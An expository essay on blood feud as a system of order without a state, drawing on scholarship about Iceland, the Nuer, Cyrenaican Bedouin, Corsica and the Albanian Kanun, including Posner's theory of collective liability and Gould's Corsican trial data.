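# Blood feud as a system of order without a state

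## What a blood feud is and how it is known

A blood feud is a hostile relationship between two groups, usually groups of kin, in which a killing creates a debt that the dead person's side must settle, either by killing someone in return or by accepting payment. Such feuds were common in societies that had no police and no ruler able to enforce a verdict, such as medieval Iceland, the Nuer cattle herders of the upper Nile, and the mountain tribes of Montenegro and northern Albania. They also persisted inside some states, as in Corsica under French rule. Since the middle of the twentieth century, many anthropologists and historians have argued that feuding served some of the functions that courts and police serve elsewhere. They still disagree about how well it did so.

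An Icelandic case from the middle of the tenth century illustrates the choices open to the wronged side in a feud. Þorkell Blund-Ketilsson died in a fire when a group of men attacked his farm. Those present included Þorvaldr, son of Tungu-Oddr, one of the most powerful men in the country. Þorkell's son Hersteinn had married the niece of another powerful man, Þórðr gellir, and Þórðr took up the case. As Lindow (1995) points out in *Bloodfeud and Scandinavian Mythology*, Þórðr could have killed someone from the opposing side. The rules also allowed a lawsuit or an arbitrated payment, and Þórðr chose to sue. The two sides fought at the local assembly, where a man died, and they fought again when Þórðr moved the case to the Althing, the yearly assembly for the whole island. Þórðr then complained from the law hill that nobody could get a fair hearing at an unfamiliar assembly. The Icelanders responded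 by dividing the country into quarters, each with its own court.

That story contains most of the elements of a feud. Iceland was a stateless society, meaning that no body held a recognised monopoly on force or could compel anyone to obey a verdict. Victims and their allies therefore had to pursue offenders and carry out judgments themselves, which economists and legal scholars call private enforcement. A vengeance group consists of the people who may avenge a killed member and who may themselves be killed for what a member did. In many feuding societies its members are agnates, relatives traced through men only, though Þórðr came into the Icelandic case through a niece's marriage. Collective liability, under which members of a group answer for an offence by any one of them, allowed Þórðr to pick a target other than the men who set the fire. Compensation is the goods, cattle or money that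 the victim's kin may take in place of a life.

### Where feud begins and ends

William Ian Miller, a law professor who works on the sagas, lists nine features of feud in *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking* (1990). First Things' *Art of the Feud* reproduces the list. Miller describes feud as a hostile relation between two groups. They recruit through kinship, but also through neighbourhood, household or dependence on a patron. They muster occasionally for limited purposes, and a single encounter rarely kills as many as ten people. Liability is collective, so the target need not be the wrongdoer and the avenger need not be the person most wronged. The sides take turns attacking, keep score, and tend to believe they are fighting about honour. Norms restrict who may be killed and how large a response may be, usually by a rough rule of equivalence. There are also accepted ways to stop the feud, temporarily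 or permanently.

Miller offered these as impressions, not a strict test, but they separate feud from similar kinds of violence. A duel or a simple revenge killing involves only the killer and the victim, and war requires much larger mobilisations than feud. The Nuer used different words for similar distinctions, according to Evans-Pritchard's *The Nuer* (1940), the study that did most to make feud central to anthropology. An individual duel was *dwac*, a raid on the neighbouring Dinka people was *pec*, a fight between two Nuer tribes was *kur*, and a feud inside one tribe was *ter*. A fight was *ter* if it could be arbitrated and cattle could be paid for the dead. Between tribes, nobody would have recognised a claim to such payment. Evans-Pritchard added that the distinction is less clear in practice because, even within a tribe, payment becomes rarer and harder to arrange as the distance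 between the two communities grows.

Scholars disagree about whether a single revenge killing is enough to make a feud. The anthropologist Leopold Pospisil, reviewing older definitions in the encyclopedia entry *Feud*, required at least three acts of violence: an injury, a revenge and a counter-revenge. If the first killer's kin accept the revenge as final, Pospisil calls it self-redress, or law if a political authority endorses that outcome. Paul Bohannan had made the same point more bluntly, writing that feud is what happens when self-help "gets out of hand". Bronisław Malinowski took nearly the opposite view and treated organised fighting between groups within one culture as a legal mechanism for adjusting their differences.

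Halsall (1999), in *Reflections on Early Medieval Violence*, used the distinction to argue that most of the famous "feuds" of early medieval western Europe were not feuds. The best-known example comes from Gaul in the 580s. A tribunal awarded Chramnesind compensation from Sichar, but Chramnesind attacked Sichar's household anyway and so forfeited half the award. He later killed Sichar and displayed the body on a fence post. Halsall reads the display as a claim to legitimacy, since a killer with a good case had no reason to hide the corpse. A vengeance killing that followed the correct procedure was lawful and closed the dispute, and the dead man's relatives had no right to retaliate. Halsall calls this kind of violence tactical because it settles the matter directly. In a true feud the violence is strategic. Each side uses killings to publicize its grievance and rally support, and each killing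 gives the other side its justification for the next attack. Halsall is also sceptical about payment in feuding societies, where it may only mean that the injured side is too weak to strike for now, but Miller counts permanent settlements among the ordinary features of feud.

The boundary with war is disputed too. Pospisil held that feud can occur only between groups that share some wider political organisation, however weak, and that fighting between politically unrelated groups is something else. Darmangeat (2026), in *The war of concepts*, rejects this test because who carries out an act cannot tell us what kind of act it is. Darmangeat distinguishes war from feud by aim. In war each side tries to defeat the other and impose its will, while in feud each side tries to even the losses. A raid for plunder has neither aim, since the raiders are not trying to settle anything, and in an agreed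 duel or set battle the parties fix the terms beforehand. Darmangeat does agree with Pospisil on the number of killings. A single compensatory killing may end the affair, and a feud develops when the parties cannot agree on whether the losses are even, so that an attack one side regards as compensation looks to the other like a new offence.

The definition of feud determines which cases are counted. If a feud begins only once a reprisal has failed to end the matter, the definition excludes every case that a single killing or a payment closed, and leaves only the failures. Anyone who wants to know whether the threat of feud keeps people in check needs the closed cases, because the threat may have worked in them. The wider definition, a relation of debt that either blood or payment can settle, includes them. It also fits the way Christopher Boehm, an anthropologist who studied Montenegro, divided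 feuds into an opening move, a middle game and an endgame. Lindow remarks that the participants had a chance to stop at nearly every decision, so the full sequence may have been fairly uncommon.

### Five societies and their evidence

The Nuer live in the swamps and savannah on both sides of the Nile, in what is now South Sudan. Evans-Pritchard put their number at about 200,000 in the book and about 300,000 in an essay of the same year, *The Nuer of the Southern Sudan* (1940), so the figures are rough. The Nuer had no government and took their feuds to a "leopard-skin chief", a ritual mediator who had no power to command anyone. Evans-Pritchard called this an "ordered anarchy".

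The fieldwork behind that phrase followed British campaigns that broke Nuer resistance between 1928 and 1930. The colonial government then asked for the study and paid for most of it. Evans-Pritchard spent about a year among the Nuer over four visits, with no interpreter and at first hardly any of the language. One morning at sunrise, a government force surrounded the camp where Evans-Pritchard was staying and took hostages to make the Nuer hand over two prophets who had led a revolt. The Nuer complained that the hostages came from the wrong lineages and so, by the logic of feud, were not liable. The book describes in detail how a chief persuades a dead man's kin to accept cattle, but Evans-Pritchard acknowledged sitting in on such talks only once, in unusual circumstances. Nuer could recite a tariff for injuries, such as ten cattle for a broken leg, but Evans-Pritchard also acknowledged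 never recording anyone who received such a payment except through a government court. The book is therefore good evidence of what Nuer thought people owed each other, but much weaker evidence of how often they paid.

People, mostly from Norway, settled Iceland between about 870 and 930. From then until 1262–64, when the island came under the Norwegian crown, it had laws and courts but no executive. Every free householder attached himself to a *goði* (plural *goðar*), a chieftain who appointed judges to the courts. The courts' gravest sentence was outlawry, the loss of all legal protection. Anyone could then kill the outlaw without penalty, but no official carried out the sentence.

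The evidence is mostly literary. Writers composed some of the family sagas hundreds of years after the events, and they idealised the past and probably described their own society more faithfully than that of their ancestors. Miller used the sagas anyway because, in Dunn's summary (*Fjorn's Notes on Bloodtaking and Peacemaking*, 2016), the writers had no reason to invent the social world in which their characters moved. That seems right for customs and assumptions, but it doesn't make the sagas reliable for numbers. Jesse Byock, in a chapter of *Conflict in Medieval Europe* (2003), objected that saga writers dwelt on crises, and that scholars who follow them miss the ordinary arrangements that held violence in check. In his account, Icelanders killed "in moderation". The law collection *Grágás*, which scribes took down from oral tradition in the twelfth century (Perrin, *Of Grey Geese and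 Burning Lawyers*), provides a partial check on the sagas. The two often disagree, and where they do, the laws are the poorer guide to what people did.

Before its state took hold in the nineteenth century, Montenegro was a country of households, clans and tribes organised through the male line. Its people called the obligation to repay a killing or a grave insult *osveta*. Boehm lived there from 1964 to 1966, and Otterbein records in *Feuding* that he also worked in the archives before and after the fieldwork. The valley where Boehm lived was half a day's walk from anywhere a vehicle could reach, and its people were still absorbed in feuds that had officially ended a century earlier. An eighty-year-old in 1965 was born around 1885, so much of what the elders knew must have come from parents and grandparents. Their recollections reminded Lindow strongly of Icelanders telling sagas. They probably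 have the same weakness, since a family has much more reason to remember an avenged brother than a quarrel that came to nothing.

The customary law of the northern Albanian highlands, the *Kanun*, regulated feuds along with marriage, property and hospitality. One of its central ideas was *besa*, a pledged word, which in a feud meant a truce during which nobody could harm the killer or the killer's kin. A Franciscan priest, Shtjefën Gjeçovi, gathered the best-known version from highlanders in the early twentieth century. Unlike the sagas, his text describes a living custom. Ergaver (2017), in *First My Brother, Then a Blood-Taker, Then My Brother Forever*, notes that blood revenge lasted in parts of the Balkans into that century. But Gjeçovi's numbered articles make custom look more uniform from valley to valley than it can have been, and they contain only what people ought to do. Outside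 records help a little for earlier periods. Ergaver found that Venetian officials ordered communities along the coast to make peace with their neighbours by the traditional methods.

Corsica differs from the other four societies because it had a state. It was part of France throughout the nineteenth century, with courts and prosecutors, but Wilson (2019), in *Feuding, Patronage and the Courts in Nineteenth-Century Corsica*, still counts at least 65 distinct feuds in those hundred years. The courts left dated records, made at the time by people outside the feud, which the other four societies mostly lack. Wilson uses them to argue that serious feuds were declining from the middle of the nineteenth century, against a reviewer who put the change after the First World War. Gould, in *Revenge as Sanction and Solidarity Display*, uses them to examine vengeance as a deliberate sanction, where other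 scholars had seen a cultural reflex. But families who settled privately, or who kept silent and waited, are harder to find in court files. Official categories are also broader than feud. Between 1826 and 1831 Corsica had nine times as many crimes against the person, relative to the rest of France, but that count includes every kind of assault.

### Three separate claims

Writers on feud often slide between three statements that need quite different evidence.

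One claim is that feud has rules. A saga, a code or an elder's account of correct behaviour is reasonable evidence for this, and all five societies provide evidence of this kind. Sometimes the rules are very exact. Among the Nuba of Sudan, in a case Pospisil takes from the anthropologist Siegfried Nadel, avengers had to kill a man for a man and a woman for a woman, of roughly the same age as the first victim. If they took more than they were owed, they had to give the other clan a person to adopt.

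The existence of rules does not show that they limit killing. A rule of one life for one life caps the reprisal, but the same code also requires a reprisal from families who might otherwise have let the matter drop. The most influential argument that the rules limit killing overall is Max Gluckman's peace-in-the-feud thesis of the 1950s. Gluckman held that the threat of feud pushes people towards settlement, because cross-cutting ties such as marriage, residence and trade give many of them kin or friends on both sides. Post-war historians took up this way of thinking, and *When Was Violence Legitimate* (2026) criticises them for assuming that feud belonged to societies without effective government, when Roman and early medieval rulers recognised some violent self-help as lawful. *Putting the Violence Back in the Late Medieval German Feud* argues that scholars of the German nobility became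 so interested in the formalities of feuding that the violence began to look almost civil. Testing whether the rules limit killing requires a count of deaths and some estimate of how many there would have been without the rules.

The last claim is that feuding produced a tolerable order. Counting killings is not enough to test this, since there may be few killings because the weak have learned not to press their claims. Evans-Pritchard thought Nuer paid compensation chiefly because they feared violence from the injured man's kin, which left a member of a small lineage much worse placed than a member of a strong one. Dunn, citing Miller, notes that the poor in Iceland could not afford to feud at all.

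## Who answers for a killing

The people who would avenge a man also answered for what he did, with their cattle or their lives, so it mattered a great deal who counted as a member of the group. That was the point of the Nuer complaint about the hostages. One of the clearest descriptions of such a group comes from the anthropologist Emrys Peters, who did fieldwork among the Bedouin of Cyrenaica, in eastern Libya, in 1949 and 1950.

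### How the Bedouin drew the group

The Bedouin said that when one of them killed another, the consequences depended on how the two men were related by descent. Peters (1967) begins from this explanation in *Some Structural Aspects of the Feud among the Camel-Herding Bedouin of Cyrenaica*. Each tribe traced its descent from a founder and divided into smaller and smaller branches. The smallest, which anthropologists called the tertiary section, had between two hundred and seven hundred members, who held pasture and wells in common and shared responsibility for killings.

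Those figures appear in *Systems of relationships among the Bedouin of Northern Cyrenaica* (Evans 1970), a master's thesis that relies on Peters for the Sa'adi, the nine tribes that held their land by right of conquest. Evans added first-hand material on another tribe, the Fawakher. He had limited Arabic and spent only about three months in the field in 1967 before tension after that year's Arab-Israeli war ended the work. His account of the Fawakher therefore describes their rules better than it shows how often people followed them.

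Membership in the section began at birth, when a father acknowledged a son as legitimate. The boy gained the right to use the section's land and water, and later he inherited animals. Once he was old enough, he took on the heaviest obligations. He might have to avenge a member killed by an outsider, and if a member killed an outsider, he might have to help pay or die for it himself. A man who moved in with his wife's people never fully belonged, however long he stayed, because his allegiance remained with his own paternal kin.

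When a man killed someone from a neighbouring section, he and his kin withdrew into their own territory with their flocks and formed a tight defensive group. They could not stay grouped for long because the animals had to move to find water and pasture. Elders from the two sides met and usually agreed on a payment. Among the Sa'adi, every adult man in the killer's section then owed an equal share. Among the Fawakher, if the killer's own elders judged the death an accident, the payment was shared only among men who had animals. If the elders judged it deliberate, the killer had to pay the whole amount himself.

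In the Bedouin's own scheme, the response to a killing also grew more severe the more distantly the two groups were related. Closely related sections normally took revenge or settled on blood money. More distant branches of a tribe feuded or raided each other, and separate tribes went to war.

Peters concluded that this scheme could not predict what people did. The Bedouin treated some killings as special cases, but these were as common, and as settled by custom, as the killings that fitted the scheme. In Peters's view, the genealogy was the Bedouin's common-sense picture of their own relationships and would mislead anthropologists who used it as a theory. Evans gives some of the reasons. About a third of the marriages in a Sa'adi section were with other sections or tribes, and men generally refused to fight people to whom a mother or a wife connected them, even when the genealogy obliged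 them to. Client families with no claim to common descent often fought beside the section whose pasture they used.

### When killer and victim belong to the same group

A killing inside a section left no separate group to claim revenge or blood money, because the people who should have avenged the victim also answered for the killer. Paying blood money would have meant admitting that the section had become two groups. Revenge, unless it came at once, would have deprived the section of a second man and made any later reconciliation harder. The Bedouin called such a killing a sin and left vengeance to God. Highland Albanians likewise held that a man cannot owe blood to his own group.

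Among the Fawakher, a man who killed an agnate still had to flee to another tribe, or the elders banished him without setting a date for his return. How they treated him depended on whom he had killed, how and why, and on his character. He could come back, but usually only after some years. The Fawakher attributed most of these deaths to accident because they found it inconceivable that anyone would plan to kill an agnate. That belief looks convenient, since it let a section take back a man whom it could neither punish in the ordinary way nor easily do without.

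Bedouin elders also disciplined members of their own section for smaller offences, before these could grow. They fined people for insults or for breaking the peace of a tent, and the offender had to pay without help from relatives. Evans regarded murder within a section as the main threat to its unity, and thought a single murder could split a large section in two.

### Posner's substitute for police

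Richard Posner argued in *A Theory of Primitive Society, with Special Reference to Law* (1980) that making a man die for something his cousin did may have been efficient, even though most modern readers find it repellent. Posner taught law at the University of Chicago and applied economics to legal rules of every kind. By "primitive" he meant societies without writing, including those described in the Homeric poems and the Norse sagas. None of them had detectives, prisons or a treasury to pay for either, and Posner claimed that kinship groups did some of the work of detectives and prisons.

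A threat of retaliation deters killing only if people believe it. A single avenger may be too weak or too frightened to act, so the threat is much more convincing when the victim's whole kin group has a duty to retaliate. The threat still matters after a society has moved from revenge to payment, because without it the killer's side would have no reason to hand over cattle as compensation.

Any of a killer's relatives may die for what he did, or lose animals for it, so they have a reason to keep a violent man in check. They are also well placed to do so because they know him and live close to him. If he kills anyway, they may give him up or even kill him themselves. Posner concluded that allowing avengers to strike someone other than the killer can make the killer himself more likely to suffer, because his relatives then want to be rid of him. He compared this to the modern rule that employers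 must pay for harm their employees do in the course of their work, which gives employers a reason to supervise them. Political scientists later modeled the same idea formally and called it in-group policing.

Collective liability also deals with killers who are too poor to pay compensation. Posner's example of a tariff is forty cattle for a free man, twenty for a slave and two for an eye. Many herders could never have paid forty cattle alone, and a penalty does not deter people who cannot pay it. If relatives must make up the difference, a society can set the compensation for a death well above what one man owns.

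Because a killer's side may escape paying, the fine must exceed the harm for the expected payment to equal it. If H is the harm and p is the chance that the killer's side pays, the fine F must satisfy p × F = H, so F = H/p. If the harm is valued at forty cattle and the chance of paying is one in two, the fine has to be eighty. Under kin liability, relatives who give up a killer raise p, and relatives who contribute animals raise the largest fine that anyone can collect. The prospect of cattle also raises p by giving the victim's family a reason besides anger to pursue the case.

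Posner also gave three reasons why the protective group consisted of relatives rather than people who chose to join together. Relatives in these societies already shared food and helped each other through bad years, so they were easy to organise. They also had a claim on what each member produced, so they lost something when one died. Finally, birth limited the size of a kin group, whereas a voluntary association could have kept recruiting until it overpowered its rivals and became a state.

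Tracing descent only through men had another advantage: each person belonged to one group. If a man killed his wife's brother, the two men were on different sides and it was clear who had to avenge the death. Where kinship also ran through mothers and marriage, the two were kinsmen, and the duty to avenge was less clear. Posner thought this might help explain why payment systems based on male descent in tribal Africa lasted better than those in medieval Europe, where people counted kin on both sides.

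Collective liability is of little use against an anonymous murder because, as Posner acknowledged, if nobody can name the killer, nobody knows which relatives to threaten. It helps when the killer is hiding among known kin or has fled and left them behind. Posner pointed to other conditions and customs that helped expose killers. People lived so close together that secrets were hard to keep, and many societies punished the concealment of a killing separately. Some held that it was unlucky to eat with the relatives of a man one had killed. Anyone who had killed a stranger could not know who those relatives were, so the only safe course was to announce the killing and let them stay away.

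The theory explains killings inside the group less well. Posner suggested that relatives who kill one of their own escape liability because they are presumed to have had good reason, such as removing a man who might bring revenge on them all. A society that could not easily establish facts would save trouble by never questioning that presumption. But the Fawakher presumed that such a death was an accident, and they still sent the killer away. Posner raised a simpler possibility in a footnote that fits them better, which is that when kin groups do all the enforcing, nobody is left to enforce anything within a group.

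Posner had little evidence that the system worked as well as the theory implied. He thought that crime rates in these societies were comparable to modern ones where comparison was possible, but he admitted that the evidence was thin. He argued that competition could produce efficient customs without anyone designing them. Efficient societies grow richer and support more people, and the larger side won wars fought with simple weapons, so the societies that lasted long enough for anthropologists to study probably had efficient customs. That reasoning is too generous, because it would count nearly any custom of a surviving society as efficient.

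*The Rise and Fall of Communal Liability in Ancient Law* (Parisi and Dari Mattiacci, 2003) argues instead that clans answered together because they owned property together, and that personal responsibility emerged later. When a clan owns its herd in common, a fine on one member falls on all of them, whether or not anyone intends it. If the rule began this way, its existence is not evidence that relatives policed one another.

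### Innocent targets and loyal kin

*Collective Responsibility*, a chapter on the economics of the subject, sets Posner's claim about efficiency beside a moral objection from the poet Charles Simic, who called collective guilt "one of the most evil notions the human race has concocted" (*Collective Responsibility* (2014)).

A man killed for his cousin's act has done nothing wrong. His death is unjust even if it is an efficient way to make other men watch their cousins more closely.

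The economics of shared liability also depend on whether a liable man could have prevented the killing. A father can often restrain a son. But a Bedouin section had hundreds of members, who were scattered in small camps for much of the winter and spring. Most of them had little control over any particular hothead, so for them liability was just a risk they were born with.

Sharing the cost also gives each man less reason to be careful. If two hundred men split a payment of forty cattle equally, each loses a fifth of an animal, and the killer loses no more than a cousin who had no part in the death. This insures members well against accidents but does little to restrain violent men. The Fawakher rule that a deliberate killer pays alone could address this, but it brings back the problem of the killer who cannot pay. It also lets his own elders decide whether the death was deliberate, and their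 section keeps its animals if they say it was.

Relatives may also protect a killer. The danger that gives them a reason to restrain him beforehand also gives them a reason to band together afterwards, as the Fawakher did when they withdrew with their flocks. If they surrender him, they lose a fighting man and may look weak to everyone else. Posner's theory depends on kin standing by each other against outsiders, since otherwise the threat of revenge is empty, but also on their being willing to give up one of their own. Groups may well have done both at different times. The theory does not predict which they will do in a given case, so we have to look at records of what relatives did.

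### What Corsican families did

Roger Gould, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, looked for an answer in Corsican trials. In 1997 the National Science Foundation funded his plan for a textual and statistical analysis of transcripts from about five hundred violent incidents between 1850 and 1890. Such records include quarrels that went no further, which are needed to determine how often one killing led to another.

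In the first study, *Collective Violence and Group Solidarity* (1999), Gould asked when a quarrel between two people turns into violence between groups, and found that it usually didn't. People joined forces to use lethal violence, or drew in the disputants' relatives, when the two sides had already confronted each other as groups before anyone was hurt. In Gould's explanation, a family first shows its numbers to make an opponent back down. If the opponent stands firm, the family's unity comes into question, because each member would rather let someone else take the risk. The family then has to prove that it can overcome that reluctance. Relatives in this account are under pressure to join the violence, nearly the reverse of what Posner expected of them.

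In the second study, from 2000, Gould found that Corsicans rarely avenged a murder. They typically did so when several people had carried out the attack together or when it had harmed somebody outside the original dispute. Revenge seldom reached beyond the nuclear family. When it did, avengers who targeted a remote relative of the offender tended to be similarly remote relatives of the victim. Avengers also chose targets for specific acts in support of the offender, not for kinship alone.

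If a man acting alone kills a neighbour during an argument over a boundary wall, his cousins have little to fear, according to Gould's findings. If a cousin helped in the attack, that cousin could become a target, and a cousin of the dead man might be the one to take revenge. Gould reads this as a deliberate match, in which the injured family shows that it is as united as the family that attacked it. He describes the act as both strategic and altruistic because the avenger takes a personal risk to benefit relatives.

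These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that, by custom, one whole family fights another whenever someone is killed. *Blood Revenge in Civil War* argues that the duty of revenge helps armed groups get individuals to take part. In Corsica the duty evidently did not do this reliably, though the island was violent enough to provide occasions for revenge. According to Wilson, its homicide rate around 1890 was four or five times that of the Seine, the next highest department in France.

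The choice of targets matters even more for Posner's theory. A relative who is in danger only if he joins in has good reason to refuse help with an attack, and perhaps to refuse shelter afterwards, but little reason to restrain a violent cousin in advance. Corsican practice, as Gould describes it, was closer to holding accomplices responsible than to holding a whole kin group responsible.

Gould measured how often revenge followed a murder, so the threat of revenge had already failed in every case he counted. Successful deterrence therefore doesn't explain why revenge was rare in those cases. A threat that works seldom has to be carried out, and a post on the blog Broadstreet makes roughly this argument, describing Gould's findings as consistent with revenge having a strategic role in keeping order. But if most murders went unavenged, a man thinking about killing someone had less to fear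 from the victim's family than the folklore suggests, unless he expected to pay or to go to prison.

Families in Corsica could see a killer arrested, tried and possibly imprisoned, and some may have been satisfied with that. A Nuer or Bedouin family that did nothing would have got nothing, so Corsica's low rate of revenge may not hold for societies without courts. The pattern of targets is harder to explain by the presence of a state, because prosecutors had no say in whom avengers killed.

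## Limits on time, place and target in Albanian customary law

Gould found that Corsican avengers tended to target a man for what he himself had done. In the highlands of northern Albania this was a rule, known as "blood follows the finger", meaning the finger that pulled the trigger. About 150 of the 1,263 articles in Gjeçovi's text of the Kanun mention blood, according to *Blood Feud in “Leke Dukagjini Code”* (Çitaku, Çeku and Emini, 2022). Many of these articles restricted when, where and against whom an avenger could act.

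Gjeçovi began publishing the articles in 1913. Five years earlier, the British traveller Edith Durham had spent eight months in the same mountains and visited about twenty-four tribes, whose main topic of conversation was the family blood feud. She described them in *High Albania* (1909) and in a shorter paper, *High Albania and Its Customs in 1908*. Her account is a useful check on Gjeçovi's, though she too depended heavily on what men told her.

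### From the killing to the funeral

A man who killed someone from another family first had to tell the public and the dead man's family that he had done it. Ahmeti's *The criminal law in the “Kanun of Lekë Dukagjini”* lists this among the killer's duties, and Durham heard that avengers did it as soon as they reached a safe place. They did it proudly, because they wanted everyone to know that their honour was clean. The announcement also left the dead man's brothers no excuse for shooting someone else on suspicion.

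The killer also had to leave the body alone. If he stabbed the corpse, he was held responsible for two killings. He had good reason not to take the dead man's rifle, since taking another man's weapon by force was one of the few offences that could be settled only by bloodshed.

Next came the besa, a truce (article 854). Friends of the killer went to the dead man's house to ask for it. If the family agreed, the truce lasted twenty-four hours, and the killer attended the funeral of the man he had shot. Tempers were at their worst that day, and the relatives also had a reason to hurry. According to Çitaku and colleagues, revenge taken on the day of the killing closed the case, so a family that granted the truce gave up that chance.

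When the one-day truce ended, the village could ask for thirty more days. If the dead man's family refused, the killer's household had to stay indoors. A month would have given the household time to bring in a crop or move its flocks, and mediators time to find out what the dead man's family might accept. Ahmeti reports that the Kanun treated granting a besa as a duty of manhood, but that families very rarely granted one to the man who had fired the shot. This is hard to reconcile with the account of the killer attending the funeral. Perhaps the truce usually protected his brothers and cousins while he stayed out of sight.

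Enemies could also make a truce much later in a feud. Durham knew of families that swore one for a few weeks to get business done. Some truces covered far more people. Durham's *In the Debatable Lands*, about a secret journey into Ottoman Kosovo, mentions a universal besa that was to last until St Dimitri's day, 6 November. She eagerly took the chance to travel under it.

The Kanun treated accidental killings more leniently than deliberate ones. A man who killed by accident hid while "the blood is hot", until respected men had looked into the case (article 933). If they agreed that he had not meant to do it, he paid a fine and owed no blood (article 934). Durham's informants were less forgiving, at least in principle. One told her that men had to walk a gun's length apart so that a turning barrel would not hit anyone, because even a chance blow had to be avenged. In practice, the elders could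 settle an accident for money. When a man playing with a rifle shot a woman through the foot, he had to pay her husband fifteen napoleons, and fifteen more if she ever died of the lameness.

### House, road and guest

Once a truce ended, the killer was safest at home. Custom barred avengers from killing a man in his own house, and the houses also made it difficult. In the outlying tribes, an extended family lived in a *kula*, a stone tower with loopholes for rifles instead of windows. Mustafa and Young (2008), in *Feud narratives*, studied the Shala valley in 2005 and 2007 and found that people had been enlarging the small windows of their old houses, perhaps because they had less to fear.

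On the road, an avenger could not shoot a man who was with a woman, a child or other companions. The presence of a woman or child therefore protected a man better than a rifle did. Durham wrote that some men had not gone out alone for years. The rules also protected bystanders, whose deaths would have brought a third family into the feud.

Durham's experience suggests that travellers were wise not to rely on this rule. Her guides were in blood with the Berisha tribe. When the party arrived, Berisha men dashed from cover to cover, howling and aiming rifles at the guides, even though the guides were in company and had a woman with them. It was "touch and go", she wrote in the 1908 paper, though the same men were soon bringing her honey and begging her to stay for a year. Her presence may not have been a fair test of the rule, because the tribesmen generally treated her as one of the men and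 ate with her, which they never did with their wives.

Guests had stronger protection, which the Kanun covers in articles 602 to 652. A host had to keep anyone under his roof safe, even a man who owed him blood, and could not harm such a man until he had moved on to another house. The duty continued after a guest left, which gave travellers some protection on roads without police. If a stranger slept one night in a house and someone attacked him on the road the next day, the host had to avenge him. A man who brought Durham water from his house told her that she was now his guest, and that he would have to avenge her if anything happened to her before somebody else took her in.

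Killers on the run relied on the same rule, since any house they reached had to give them food and protection. Over the centuries, many Montenegrins fled blood feuds into Albania and many Albanians fled them into Montenegro. Durham thought this flight had done much to mix the two populations.

### Payment and brotherhood

The dead man's family could end the feud by taking money, or by forgiving the killer after friends and the parish priest had come to the house to plead for him. If the family chose money, guarantors agreed to prevent the feud from resuming (articles 972 to 974). The elders set a date for payment, which nobody could change.

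The two sides might then become brothers. Under article 988, a friend tied the little fingers of the killer and of the man who had been owed blood, pricked them with a needle and let a drop from each fall into two small glasses of brandy or water. The two men exchanged glasses, crossed arms and drank, and their companions fired their guns in celebration. The two men were now "new brothers of the same father, the same mother". Brothers could not owe each other blood, so no debt remained. When the two sides came from unrelated tribes, one usually also gave the other a bride.

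Families took much longer to come to terms than the articles of customary law suggest. Durham learned what a killer owed in Maltsia e madhe, the group of tribes north of Scutari (now Shkodër). He owed about £24 to the dead man's family, if they would take it, and £36 to Ottoman-appointed officials who sat on a council in Scutari with delegates from the tribes. The officials had no other pay and reportedly did not want the killings to stop. If their fees were late, they seized any man of the killer's tribe who came down to market and held him until someone paid. The relative entitled to demand the debt, called the lord of blood, usually preferred to shoot the offender. In Durham's account, the families then came to terms only after several people had died on each side.

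### Who could be killed

Under article 898 of the "old" Kanun, only the man who fired the weapon became liable to be killed in revenge. Article 899 barred the dead man's family from pursuing or killing the killer's brothers, nephews or cousins. The family was owed a single life, and article 887 valued the lives of good and bad men equally. If the avengers killed two men for one, they owed a life themselves.

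Durham found that in the remoter tribes any male of the offender's house could be killed in revenge, even a quite distant cousin, and that between tribes any man of the offender's tribe could be. A man could die for an offence he had never heard of. Mustafa and Young quote the ethnographer Margaret Hasluck, whose work on Albanian custom appeared in 1954, as calling the practice "family and collective vengeance". Çitaku and colleagues report that liability spread over the centuries from close relatives to first and second cousins.

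Gjeçovi and Durham also give conflicting histories of the rule. Gjeçovi attributed the narrow version to the "old" Kanun, which made wider revenge look like a later corruption. Durham found wider revenge in places where she believed nobody had modified the blood laws, which would make the narrow rule the reform. Her account seems more likely. The Hungarian scholar Franz Nopcsa warned that Gjeçovi's edition presented custom as the northern clergy wished to see it, and a priest who hoped to save innocent cousins would have welcomed evidence that the old law spared them. But custom varied by district, and each rule may have been old in some places.

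Helpers were liable even under the narrower rule. A man from outside the quarrel who helped with a killing became a target for blood vengeance himself (article 831). Durham heard of a girl who eloped with a distant cousin on her father's side, which her tribe regarded as incest. Within the year the family shot the bridegroom and his brother, who had helped the couple escape, but Franciscans saved the bride.

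Women were almost entirely outside the feud. Killing a married woman created two debts, one to her husband's family and one to her own, and people considered a gun unfit for fighting once it had killed a woman. If a house had no men left, a woman could take revenge herself. In theory she could then be killed in return, but Durham gathered that shooting her would have been very bad form, and could not find a recent case. When Durham told a man from Shala, a tribe that "shoots freely", that English law hanged women for murder, he was horrified and asked where anyone could find a man to do it.

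Because of this immunity, a household could keep going when its men could not leave the house. At Vraka, an Orthodox village near Scutari, the men were at odds with their Muslim neighbours and could have been shot anywhere on the way to town, so the women did all the buying and selling.

A woman's immunity did not protect her from her own relatives. Durham was told of a recent case in which a wife had left her husband and was living with soldiers in Scutari. Her husband complained to her brother, the head of her family, who gave him the cartridge to shoot her with. Because her family had agreed to it, nobody was left to avenge her.

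Ahmeti also lists children, priests, the old, the sick and the mentally ill as exempt. Boys were probably less safe than this list implies. Durham counted a tribesman as a fighting man at fifteen and "no mean foe at twelve", and some accounts of the custom allow avengers to kill a killer's sons once the period of grace is over.

The exemption for priests was useful because a priest could go to either family and plead with them in the name of the parish (article 675). It appears in the opening part of the Kanun, which deals with the Church (Sadiku 2014). The Albanian scholar Syrja Pupovci thought Gjeçovi had exaggerated the Church's privileges in that part, so the written rule may be stricter than the custom it records.

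### Fire and shame

Blood was a debt to the victim's family, and a killer might owe the community a fine as well. Gjeçovi's text treats the two separately. A man who shot someone for raping a woman of his family owed neither (article 953). If he shot someone for seizing his weapons, he owed blood but no fine (article 954).

In more serious cases the elders burned the killer's house. They could also forbid him to work his land for a year or two, and among the Dukaghini tribes they could destroy his crops, fell his trees and slaughter his animals. Durham was told that the elders could not put anyone to death, because that would have started another feud. Ahmeti, however, lists a death sentence among the Kanun's punishments, along with expulsion from the tribe and a form of outlawry.

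Some of these penalties were for breaking the rules of feud. Anyone who took revenge on another person's behalf without authority lost his house and movable goods and had to leave the district with his whole family, which gave people a strong reason to stay out of others' quarrels.

But the elders also burned the houses of men who had followed the rules. An avenger who killed a member of his own tribe faced this penalty unless the council thought the killing justified, even though his neighbours would have despised him for doing nothing. Highlanders attributed both the duty to take revenge and the punishment to Lek Dukagjini, the medieval nobleman after whom they named the Kanun. Durham could not believe that one lawgiver had ordered both. She guessed that he had adopted an old custom of revenge and added a heavy penalty to discourage it, and that the penalty had "signally failed".

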